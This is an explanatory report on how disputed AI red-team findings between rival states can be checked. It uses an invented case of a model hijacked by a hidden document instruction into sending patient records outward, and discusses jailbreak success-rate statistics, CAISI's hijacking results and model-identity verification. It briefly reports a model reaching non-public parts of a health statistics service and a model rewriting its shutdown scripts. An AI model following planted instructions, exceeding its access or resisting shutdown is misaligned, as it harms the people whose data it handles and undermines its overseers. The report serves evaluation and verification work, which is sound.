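# Adjudicating Contested AI Red-Team Findings Between Rival States

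## How a red-team finding becomes a dispute between states

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it behave badly. The term comes from military exercises, in which a "red team" plays the enemy. AI developers red-team their own models before release, and government laboratories and outside researchers do the same. Testers write prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards, hide instructions in documents that the model will read, or give it tools and an opportunity to misuse them. If an attempt works, the testers may have a finding, which is a claim that a particular model showed a particular dangerous behavior under specified conditions.

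Testers who find a fault ordinarily tell the developer, who tries to fix it. A dispute can arise when the testers work for one government and the developer is based in a rival country. The developer's government may reject a true finding to protect exports or national prestige, and the testers' government may overstate a weak one to damage a competitor. No international body exists to rule on such disputes, so everyone else has to judge from whatever evidence the two sides release.

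In a hypothetical case, a government laboratory tests Heron, a model from a company in a rival country. The laboratory builds a copy of a hospital's computer network and asks Heron to update the appointment system. In a document that Heron has to read for the task, the laboratory hides a one-line instruction to send the patient records to an outside address. Heron sends them in 31 of 50 attempts. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts judged to have produced the unwanted behavior, is 62%. The laboratory's government publishes a two-page summary and warns other countries against the model, which makes it the accusing state. The government of Heron's home country, the host state, calls the summary a smear the same afternoon.

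Meanwhile, a health minister in another country is about to sign a contract for Heron. Her government is the third party, meaning a state or body on neither side that must decide what to believe. She has a summary that includes a number and a denial that doesn't, and she can't check either. Asking which government is more honest won't help her much, because a government with an obvious motive can still be right. The first half of the story resembles real events, since US government testers have published results on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

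### Six ways to deny a finding

A specific objection from the host state is more useful to the minister than a flat "no", because she can ask what evidence would settle it. The usual objections can be sorted informally into six types, and the examples all come from the Heron case.

1. *The accusing state fabricated the evidence.* A screenshot cannot settle this, since anyone can make one. A full set of attack artifacts does better. These are the prompts, settings, outputs and tool logs, and anything else recorded from an attack that helps others check it. They should come with proof that nobody edited them later. Even then a forger can seal a forgery, and the seal shows only that the file has stayed the same since. The charge loses most of its force once somebody outside the accusing state runs the attack and sees the same behavior.

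2. *The laboratory tested the wrong model.* It may have used an old version, a copy that someone had altered, or a reseller's service that ran something cheaper under Heron's name. Here the minister needs evidence of identity. If Heron is an open-weight model, anyone can download and run its trained parameters (its weights), and the laboratory can publish a cryptographic hash of the files it used. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file, so the host state can compare it with the hash of the developer's release. If Heron runs only on the developer's servers, the laboratory never had the files. Much of the best evidence then belongs to the company whose government is issuing the denial.

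3. *Nobody can repeat the result.* Two kinds of test bear on this. Reproduction means running the recorded attack again on the same model under the same conditions. Replication is a fresh test of the same claim by a different team with its own prompts or tools, and it is usually the more persuasive of the two. A single failed attempt proves little. If Heron obeys the hidden line 62% of the time, it ignores the line 38% of the time, so a host-state official who tries the attack once and sees nothing may be reporting honestly about a model that has the fault.

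4. *The setup was artificial.* The host state now accepts that Heron sent the records, and argues that no real hospital would run it that way. Perhaps the laboratory had switched off a filter, or had given Heron administrator rights that a booking assistant would never have. The minister needs a complete description of the setup, followed by further runs that change one feature at a time. Suppose the behavior disappears when the filter is on. Then the host state has a point, and the finding shrinks to a claim about Heron without its filter. That smaller claim may still matter to her, if her hospitals plan to run the model without one.

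5. *The behavior is not dangerous.* More transcripts will not help, because both sides agree about what happened and disagree about how much it matters. What helps is a set of severity criteria, meaning rules fixed in advance for ranking how dangerous a confirmed behavior is. Comparisons help too. If the accusing state's own leading model sends the records in 29 of 50 attempts under the same attack, a warning about Heron alone is misleading, even though every figure in it is correct.

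6. *The developer has fixed the fault.* To check this, a tester runs the recorded attack on both the old version and the new one. The old version should still fail, or else something is wrong with the test. The tester then varies the attack, because a developer can block one sentence without touching the weakness underneath. If Heron is open-weight there is a further problem: a new release does nothing to the copies that people have already downloaded.

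A government concedes much more with some of these denials than with others. If it complains of an artificial setup, it has accepted that the transcript is genuine. If it announces a fix, it has accepted that there was something to fix, which contradicts any earlier claim that the laboratory invented the finding. The minister should therefore keep a dated list of the host state's statements. She should also remember that any of the six denials can be true. A laboratory can test the wrong version by mistake, and an honest tester can build a scenario so contrived that the result means very little outside it.

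Accusing states can also change their claims during a dispute. If the laboratory answers the complaint about the filter by citing a different attack on a different version of Heron, it has made a new finding and left the old one undefended.

### A real denial: the distillation advisory

An exchange in September 2026 shows how little a government's denial can contain, though it concerned distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) rather than a red-team finding. On September 8, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation. The agencies added that this had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness", as Lim and Kok reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). China called the accusation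 "groundless", and its foreign ministry's spokesperson rejected it while saying that she had not read the reports.

The distillation accusation was about how companies had trained their models. Unlike a red-team finding, which is about how a finished model behaves under attack, it gives a neutral laboratory no attack to rerun. Most of the relevant evidence would be in the account and usage records of the American companies whose models the Chinese firms allegedly copied. Testing DeepSeek's models would provide indirect evidence at best.

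The form of the reply does carry over to red-teaming. The agencies had made at least three claims: that the firms had taken outputs from American models, that they had done so maliciously, and that the Chinese government probably knew. "Groundless" rejects all of them at once. An outsider cannot tell whether China disputes that the firms collected the outputs, accepts that they did but sees nothing malicious in it, or objects only to the claim about the government. The word matches none of the six denials above, so no one can tell from it what evidence to ask for.

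A foreign ministry has strong reasons to reject such a charge at once whether or not it is true, so the quick rejection is little evidence of guilt or innocence. And a spokesperson who has not read the reports has no information about them. A third party does best to set the rejection aside and wait for a specific objection, preferably from someone who has read the material. Similar caution applies to the accusing side. A charge from three agencies that withhold the underlying records is a good reason to investigate, but it does not settle the matter.

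### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments still talked about AI despite their quarrel over distillation. Twelve days after the accusation, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lim and Kok, Bessent said afterwards that the US had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

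President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington. On September 25, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. The next day the governments announced more modest plans to establish a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

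The governments used different names for the dialogue. China called it an AI dialogue. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House may simply have preferred its own name, but the difference could cause trouble later if one side complained about a fairly ordinary model and the other replied that the arrangement covered only super intelligence.

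By mid-November, neither government had publicly specified who would staff the incident channel, what counted as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that such a channel would need named contacts, a way of classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. He thought the two sides could set it up without first trusting each other. There is some reason for doubt, since US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

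Even a channel that worked perfectly might do little to help with a disputed finding. In a November 10 speech, Bessent said that either government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving "its models", as EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) words it. This probably means that each side would report trouble with its own models, but an accusing state wants to report trouble with the other side's. Officials may let the channel carry such complaints too, but neither government has said so publicly.

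Incidents and findings also differ in who holds the evidence. OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The owner of such a service can have its own logs, which an investigator can compare with the developer's. When a government laboratory attacks a model inside a simulated network, as in the Heron case, there is no outside victim and there may be no second set of logs. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the proposed alert system lacked private-sector involvement. That gap would be serious for red-team findings, because developers hold the version histories and server records that could show which model a laboratory had tested.

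The dialogue offered more on testing than the incident channel did, at least on paper. In the same speech, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). If both governments counted successful attacks the same way, they would have one fewer thing to argue about in a case like Heron's. But exchanging methods falls far short of testing each other's models or accepting each other's results. Bessent was also stating an American expectation, and China's public summary of the dialogue did not list testing, according to EconoTimes.

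Whether the November round took place is not publicly known. As of November 17, the governments had announced no separate date for it. Officials may have met without publicity, or the governments may have treated the leaders' November 19 meeting in Shenzhen as the round, since Bessent had said beforehand that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Chinese account of that meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence, among other things. Neither remark concerns how to test a model. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also said in Shenzhen that the US opposed global regulation that could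 control or stifle AI. That position makes an international testing body look unlikely in the near term.

Bessent described only one concrete AI outcome from the meeting. He told CNBC on November 20 that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The meeting produced no public result on testing. The presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

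Bessent also told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese AI models being used in cyberattacks. In the remarks AsiaOne carried, he did not say which models he meant, what they had done or under what conditions. Without those details, China could hardly have responded with any of the six denials, and a laboratory in a third country would not have known what to test.

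## Stating a finding precisely enough to be checked

If the accusing state had said only that Heron is unsafe, no laboratory could have tested the claim. The accusing state could defend it, because most models will probably do something harmful for a person who tries long enough. The host state could deny it just as sincerely, because Heron may also handle thousands of ordinary hospital bookings without trouble. The research group tairc points out in *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* that "unsafe", "concerning" and even "successful attack" are conclusions, and that testers should write the scoring rule before they know the results.

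"Heron sent patient records to an outside address in 31 of 50 attempts" is far better, because another laboratory could try to reproduce the result. But it still omits important details. The first laboratory may have written one hidden instruction, or written forty and reported the one that worked best. It may have counted a run as a success when Heron sent a single record, or only when Heron sent them all. An honest tester could make any of these choices, and each one changes the number.

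### What an attack success rate estimates

Red-teamers who publish an attack success rate run some attacks to learn how a model would respond to attacks that nobody has run, much as a pollster interviews a thousand people to learn about millions. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. Heron's 62% is a fact about fifty runs in one laboratory, but the warning to hospitals abroad is about the underlying probability, for which those runs are only evidence.

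That probability has no definite value until somebody fixes three things, which Chouldechova and colleagues together call a probabilistic threat model:

- The *success criteria* are a rule that takes a request and the model's response, and returns 1 if the response counts as the unwanted behavior and 0 if it doesn't.
- The *goal distribution* is the range of harmful things that attackers might ask for, and how often each comes up.
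- The *conditions* are the attacker's access, information and resources, and any limits on what the attacker may do.

In its simplest form, the attack success probability is the chance that the rule returns 1 when someone draws a request from the goal distribution and gives it to the model once under those conditions. If two laboratories define any of these differently, they are estimating different probabilities, even if both call the result an "attack success rate".

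A comparison between rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a medical trial that fails this condition because it compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one, a flaw that enrolling more patients would not fix. *Measurement validity* requires that each rate measure the probability it is supposed to measure. Testers can never apply the ideal rule or try every request, so they use a judge and a finite list of requests, either of which can be a poor substitute.

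The list can include requests that aren't clearly harmful. A large study by Chu and colleagues used 160 "harmful" requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova's team reviewed the ten requests in the study's political category and judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy in one case, would be borderline in seven, and would clearly not violate it in two. A model that answered all ten could therefore score 100% in that category with only one clear violation. Judges can also distort a comparison if they make more mistakes on one model's answers than on another's.

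### How the count of tries changes the number

If an attack works 1% of the time per try, two laboratories can test it on the same model and honestly report very different success rates. The first puts each of 200 forbidden requests to the model once. About two get through, so it reports a rate of 1%. The second puts each request to the model 100 times and counts the request as a success if any of the tries worked. The chance that all 100 tries fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one works is about 63%, which is the rate the second laboratory reports.

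If each of *K* independent tries works with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. But the tries may not be independent. If a model is set to give the same answer every time, repeating a prompt doesn't help the attacker, and a company may block an account after the tenth try.

An average success rate also doesn't show how the successes are spread across requests. Suppose two models are tested on the same 100 forbidden requests. On the first model, every request succeeds 1% of the time, while on the second, one request always succeeds and the other 99 never do. With one try per request, both models have a success rate of about 1%. With 100 tries per request, about 63 requests succeed at least once on the first model, but still only one does on the second. A laboratory that has only the average therefore cannot work out how many requests would succeed at least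 once in 100 tries.

Chouldechova's team found this effect in real models. They put 100 malicious requests to two versions of Meta's Llama 2 under 49 different settings, and collected 49 responses to each request under each setting. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% under almost all settings. The share of requests that got through at least once rose as the team raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random. At higher temperatures many requests became less likely to succeed, but more of them went from practically no chance to a small one, which can produce a success over 49 tries.

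The team had in mind a published comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported that their own jailbreak (a technique for getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an older method. They sampled 392 responses to each request with their jailbreak and kept the most promising one, but sampled only one response with the older method. Even a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting through at least once in 392 tries. The newer jailbreak may still be better, but these two success rates don't establish that.

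Repeating a plain request can work almost as often as a sophisticated jailbreak. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaks, and the best had an 88% success rate on the smallest Llama 2 chat model. The unaltered requests, asked once, had a 31% success rate. Chouldechova's team asked the same unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature, and for 83% of them at least one answer was judged a success. The two teams used different judges, which may explain some of the gap between 31% and 83%, but probably not most of it.

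The success rate that matters to the health minister depends on how many times the attacker can try. Someone who has downloaded a model can ask it the same question as many times as they like, so the right figure is the chance of at least one success. An instruction hidden in a single document has one chance to work each time Heron reads it, so the single-try rate fits better. If the attacker plants a hundred such documents, the chance of at least one success matters again, unless the hospital notices the failed attempts first.

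Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define the rates they report ambiguously and omit the calculation from the accompanying code. This is hard to fix once a dispute has begun, because nobody can recalculate a rate under a different definition unless the testers logged the individual attempts.

### Claims of existence, rate and comparison

An existence claim asserts that a model did something at least once under stated conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart made one in July 2026 about Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Khanna (2026), a member of the US Congress, quoted their finding that its safeguards "did not prevent it from attempting cyber exploit development" in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. To refute such a claim, the host state has to show that the event did not happen as described. It could allege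 that the evidence was fabricated or came from the wrong model, or it could argue that the judge misread the outcome. For example, Heron may have written that it had sent the records when no message left the network.

Failing to reproduce a behavior does not refute the claim that it can occur. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that none does, as the Georgetown research center CSET (2025) put it. The host state therefore cannot use red-teaming to prove that nobody can hijack Heron, and one confirmed case would refute that claim.

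A rate claim is about how often the behavior occurs, and a repeat test refutes it by producing a clearly different rate under the same conditions. The number of runs needed depends on the rate. A critic can also accept every run but object to how the laboratory chose the attack. Suppose the laboratory wrote forty hidden instructions, tried each one fifty times, and published only the best score. If all forty work half the time, the highest score will typically be about 65%. Heron's 62% would then be unremarkable, and the true rate would be nearer 50%. The laboratory can avoid this problem by choosing the best-scoring instruction first and then measuring its rate on new runs.

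The host state can defeat a claim that one model is worse than another by showing that the two rates measure different things or that the gap closes when testers treat both models alike. It doesn't have to dispute any transcripts. Comparisons between kinds of harm are especially weak. A laboratory may report that Heron resists requests about weapons better than requests about fraud, when the difference comes only from its having chosen fraud requests that were easier to get past the model.

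Governments can shift from one kind of claim to another without noticing. For example, the Heron laboratory has evidence for a rate in one scenario, but a warning that Heron is more dangerous than other models needs evidence about those models.

### CAISI's 2025 figures for DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The evaluation was the first comprehensive comparison of DeepSeek with leading American models by a government agency, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

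NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, reports two results that bear on red-teaming. With a common jailbreak, the DeepSeek model R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to be hijacked by planted instructions, as in the Heron case. In a simulation, some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on login details.

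These are comparative claims, and they are much easier to check than a claim that a model is "unsafe". CAISI named the model versions and the kind of attack. It chose R1-0528 for the headline figures because it was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, a choice that favored DeepSeek. Anyone can download the weights, so another laboratory's test should quickly reproduce the 94% rate if it is true, and CAISI risked being contradicted if it is not.

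The announcement alone does not make clear what probability the 94% figure estimates. It does not name the jailbreak, give the number of requests or tries, or define "responded", which could cover anything from a usable recipe to a vague paragraph. A third party needs the full report's sections on benchmarks and methods before it relies on the figure. The "12 times" figure is also ambiguous, because it could describe an increase from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, and a buyer might react very differently to the two.

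A press article, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025), gave rates of 95 to 100% for DeepSeek under public jailbreaks and 5 to 12% for the American models. For one hijacking task, stealing two-factor login codes, it gave 37% for the older DeepSeek R1 and 4% for the American models, a ninefold difference. The 94% figure is just below the article's jailbreak range for DeepSeek. Both could be right if they cover different models or different parts of the test, but a hostile spokesperson could present them as a contradiction.

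China could fairly have contested several things. The best objection, in my view of the evidence as it stands, would have been about configuration.

Ticong reported that CAISI ran the models from downloaded weights instead of going through the developers' services. That can't be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public. CAISI must have reached those through a hosted service, where a company can add its own filters, so it may have compared DeepSeek's models without added filters to GPT-5 and Opus 4 with them. CAISI could answer that people who download DeepSeek's models also get them without added filters. Both points are valid, and they limit the finding to DeepSeek's models when users run them themselves without adding filters.

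The choice of American models is also open to question. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, the developer Hartford complained that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models. His complaint is overstated, since one of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, is open-weight, but it has some merit. A third party should look for the figure for gpt-oss alone, which would help show how much of the gap comes from DeepSeek and how much from comparing open models with closed ones. Hartford, who makes uncensored models, accepts that DeepSeek's are easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-tuned American ones.

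A host could also have pointed out that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's new V3.2, as Tom's Hardware noted at the time. This omission limits the finding to the older versions but does not refute it.

The political claims about the report were the easiest to attack. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But according to MeriTalk, CAISI had written that including a model in the report was not a claim that the model was superior, on any task or in general, and that its measurements had known "methodological limitations". China could have used these caveats to rebut Lutnick, but that would not have challenged the 94% figure.

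Neither DeepSeek nor the Chinese government appears to have published a direct reply to the figures. The closest is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which came more than a year later and tested a newer model. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the assessment, though Concordia AI says that DeepSeek had no power to revise or veto the results. Attacks that adapted to the model's defenses cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Adding guardrails improved its robustness by 18 to 47 points. In a separate test, the model rewrote scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them.

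This can't refute a claim about R1-0528, and subtracting Concordia AI's points from CAISI's percentages would be a mistake because they measure different things. It does support the objection about configuration, and it also supports CAISI's broader concern, because an evaluator paid by DeepSeek found that jailbreaks still worked well on a model without guardrails. A month earlier, a Chinese AI-safety group had likewise found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls but still had gaps, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

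CAISI has since published a more fully specified claim about another Chinese company's model. In the hijacking tests for its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers tried 31 public attacks on each model, picked the most effective one on one set of scenarios, and measured it on another. For cyber misuse, they used 30 requests and the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model, so a single answer changes the rate by more than three percentage points.

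CAISI also disclosed that it tested the American models with their developers' system-level safeguards switched on but added none to the Chinese open-weight models, to match how people would run them on their own machines. It warned that tests through the Chinese developers' own services might give different results. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. Because CAISI is a US agency, publishing this good result for a Chinese model makes its bad results for Chinese models a little more believable.

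### The V4 report and the "secret benchmarks" complaint

CAISI's 2026 report on DeepSeek V4 Pro covered capability and cost but gave no jailbreak or hijacking results. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models about two months old.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides used different tests. CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of them non-public. On PortBench, a private programming test that CAISI built, DeepSeek V4 scored 44%, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 60%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a restricted set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, the same models scored 46%, 63% and 79%. DeepSeek did far better on well-known public tests. It scored 90% on a set of graduate-level science questions, against 91% for Opus 4.6, and it beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics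 tests.

DeepSeek may have trained, deliberately or not, on material that contained the public questions, which would inflate its scores. Or the public tests may have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. An outsider who can't see the private tasks will struggle to tell which explanation is right.

Hartford had already complained about secret benchmarks before the V4 report, in response to the 2025 evaluation. He quoted the phrase "private benchmarks built by CAISI" from NIST's announcement and objected that nobody could reproduce or verify them. In the same sentence, NIST also mentioned public benchmarks and said that CAISI built the private ones with academic institutions and other federal agencies.

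The complaint is weaker against the V4 report. CAISI named both non-public tests, said it had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, and listed its main settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. The host state still can't inspect the private questions, but CAISI has a good reason to withhold them, because developers could train on anything it published. The problem is more serious for red-team findings. The hijacking and cyber-misuse tests in the GLM-5.2 report are also private, so Z.ai can't check whether the 30 malicious requests were really malicious.

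Committing to the benchmarks in advance stops an agency from dropping the tests that gave inconvenient results, but a government can still hold back a whole report. Khanna cited press reports that CAISI had been prevented from publishing some model assessments, and asked the Commerce Secretary to explain. If those reports are right, third parties may be seeing only some of CAISI's findings, with no way to tell how they were chosen.

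### A claim sheet for Heron

The accusing state could have attached a one-page sheet to its warning. The example below is invented, including the details it adds to the Heron case. Most of its items follow from the threat model described above or from tairc's advice on what testers should record.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A rate claim: under the conditions below, Heron sends patient records to an outside address in about 62% of runs. |
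| Model | Heron 2.1, through the developer's paid service, March 3–4. |
| Settings | Developer's defaults. Full text of the standing instructions attached. |
| Tools and permissions | Heron can read documents, change appointments and send email. It has no administrator rights. |
| Safeguards | The developer's optional filter on outgoing email was off. |
| Task and attack | Heron updates the appointment system. A referral letter contains a one-line hidden instruction, attached in full. |
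| Choice of attack | The laboratory wrote 12 instructions, chose the best after 10 trial runs of each, and left the trial runs out of the result. |
| Counting | 50 runs, each on a fresh copy of the network, with one try per run. The laboratory reports every run. |
| Success rule | Written before testing: at least one complete patient record reaches the outside address. Two staff members checked the mail logs. |
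| Result | 31 successes in 50 runs. |
| Comparison | None. The laboratory tested no other model. |
| Not claimed | That Heron does this with the filter on or in other tasks, or that it would do so this often in a real hospital. |
| What would refute it | A clearly different rate in a large enough repeat under the same conditions, or mail logs showing that the records never arrived. |

The line about the filter will hurt the accusing state somewhat, because the host state will quote it the same afternoon. Leaving it out would do more damage, because the host state could then run the attack with the filter on, see nothing happen, and tell the minister in good faith that the finding was false.

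## Proving which model was tested

The claim sheet identifies the model as Heron 2.1, reached through the developer's paid service on March 3 and 4. If the host state replies "that was not our model", this entry gives the accusing state little evidence to the contrary. The service uses the label "Heron 2.1" to route requests to a combination of weights, instructions, filters and software, any of which the developer can change while keeping the label. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) calls a claim "unbound" when nobody can determine from the name which configuration the testers examined. An unbound claim may be true, but if a second laboratory fails to repeat it, nobody can tell whether the claim was wrong or the system had changed.

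### Open, hosted and unreleased models

A denial that the tested model was the developer's is weakest for an open-weight model, because comparing hashes shows whether the laboratory ran the developer's files. A third party can also download the files from the developer and repeat the attack, which addresses the suspicion that the accusing laboratory retrained the model to misbehave.

Testers can prove which open-weight model they tested only if they ran the files themselves. Many people use these models through hosting companies, whose versions may behave differently. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had released. If a finding was obtained through such a service, the developer can fairly say that it is about the service.

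The developer of a hosted model can change the system without notice. OpenAI attaches a "system fingerprint" to some answers, a code meant to identify the configuration that produced them. Over two months in spring 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis sent identical requests under six OpenAI model names and collected 69,600 of these codes. Four of the names included a date, and developers generally treat such versions as frozen. Even the steadiest of these four returned 37 different codes, and its most common code came with fewer than 19% of answers. Many of the changes may have affected only hardware or serving software, not the weights, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the code covers.

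Some silent changes alter behavior. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, and the company reversed it within four days. Two laboratories testing a week apart could have examined different models under the same name. Developers don't always know about changes, so one who insists that nothing changed may be honestly mistaken. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) recounts how bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and went undetected for weeks.

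An unreleased model is the hardest case, because only the host side holds a copy. The accusing state may have had temporary access before release, or may be relying on a leak. It cannot hash the model's files or query the model again. If the developer provided a hash of the model when it granted access, the accusing state can later check whether the model the developer produces matches that hash. Otherwise the accusing state has only transcripts, and the host state can deny that the model exists.

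### What has to be fixed besides the weights

Two laboratories can run identical weights and still get different results. The table applies this to Heron, and its examples are invented.

| What to fix | How it could change the Heron result |
|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before any request) | One line telling Heron to ignore commands found inside documents might cut the 62% sharply. |
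| Filters | A filter on outgoing email could stop the records after Heron has tried to send them. |
| Sampling settings | At a very low temperature Heron may do the same thing in almost every run, which pushes the count toward 0 or 50. |
| Numerical precision | Rounding the weights makes Heron cheaper to run and can tip a close decision either way. |
| Tools and permissions | Without the email tool, Heron has no way to send anything. |
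| Serving software and hardware | Small differences in arithmetic can also tip close decisions. |

Such changes happen in practice. Chauvin and colleagues list three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or faulty updates altered the system prompt of xAI's Grok on the social network X. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compares versions of Llama 3.1 at different levels of precision. A heavily rounded version answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the version at ordinary precision, although the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in. The share of toxic answers was nearly the same (2.4% against 2.6%). So a host state that blames rounding for a bad result may be right, but it should have to show that rounding affects the behavior in question.

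### How a hash commitment works

A developer can commit itself to one exact version of a model without showing it to anyone:

1. The developer runs the weights file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters.
2. It publishes the string with a date, or deposits it with a body that both governments accept. Nobody can work back from the string to the weights.
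3. When a dispute begins, the developer gives the file to a laboratory, or loads it into hardware that the laboratory can check.
4. The laboratory computes the hash itself. If the strings match, the file is the committed one, because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

The developer can hash the system prompt, filter rules and settings as well, and then hash the list of hashes to get one string for the whole configuration. Short items need some random text added first. Otherwise, someone could guess the wording of a system prompt, hash the guess and see whether it matches. (The same method can seal a log of the attack.)

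The hash's publication date matters because, if the developer first publishes a hash after the accusation, it can patch Heron, hash the patched file and call that file version 2.1.

Hashes are also stricter than most disputes require. Saving the same numbers in another file format, or rounding them, produces a completely different hash. A mismatch therefore proves that the files differ but not that the models behave differently. Schnabl and colleagues address rounding by having secure hardware do it and sign a statement that links the hash of the full model to the hash of the rounded one.

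A commitment alone would not settle the Heron case, because the laboratory only exchanged text with the service. The case would also require evidence linking that text to the hashed weights.

### Comparing the outputs of two models

One way to make the connection is to treat it as a two-sample problem, as Gao and colleagues do. A tester collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then uses a statistical test to check whether both sets could have come from the same source.

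Their test compares answers to the same prompt position by position and counts how often the same token (a word or piece of a word) appears in the same place. Let *A* be the average count for two answers from the trusted copy, *B* the average for two answers from the service, and *C* the average for one answer from each. The distance between the sources is

*D* = *A* + *B* − 2*C*.

If both sources are the same model, answers from different sources are about as similar as answers from the same source, so *D* is close to zero. To check whether a larger *D* could be due to chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets and recalculate *D* each time. If the original *D* is larger than nearly all the shuffled values, the sources probably differ.

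In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers per prompt from each source, the test detected rounded and watermarked models at a median rate of 77.4%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. An audit of a commercial service cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, a provider whose services passed every test.

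Later work found the test less dependable. In experiments reported in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), it detected rounding in smaller models less than 20% of the time, and a difference in serving software alone could produce a false result. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) considers a provider that tries to avoid detection by sending only some requests to a substitute model. Its test ranks each answer from the service among answers that the tester generates with a local copy of the claimed model. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely.

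Honest providers choose their own temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeated words, which also change the text. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a method meant to distinguish the effects of these settings from those of model substitution. The method measures how unlikely each answer is under the claimed model. Since an honest setting tends to shift all the answers together, the method first finds the single temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still look very unlikely and flags the batch if there are more than honest settings normally produce.

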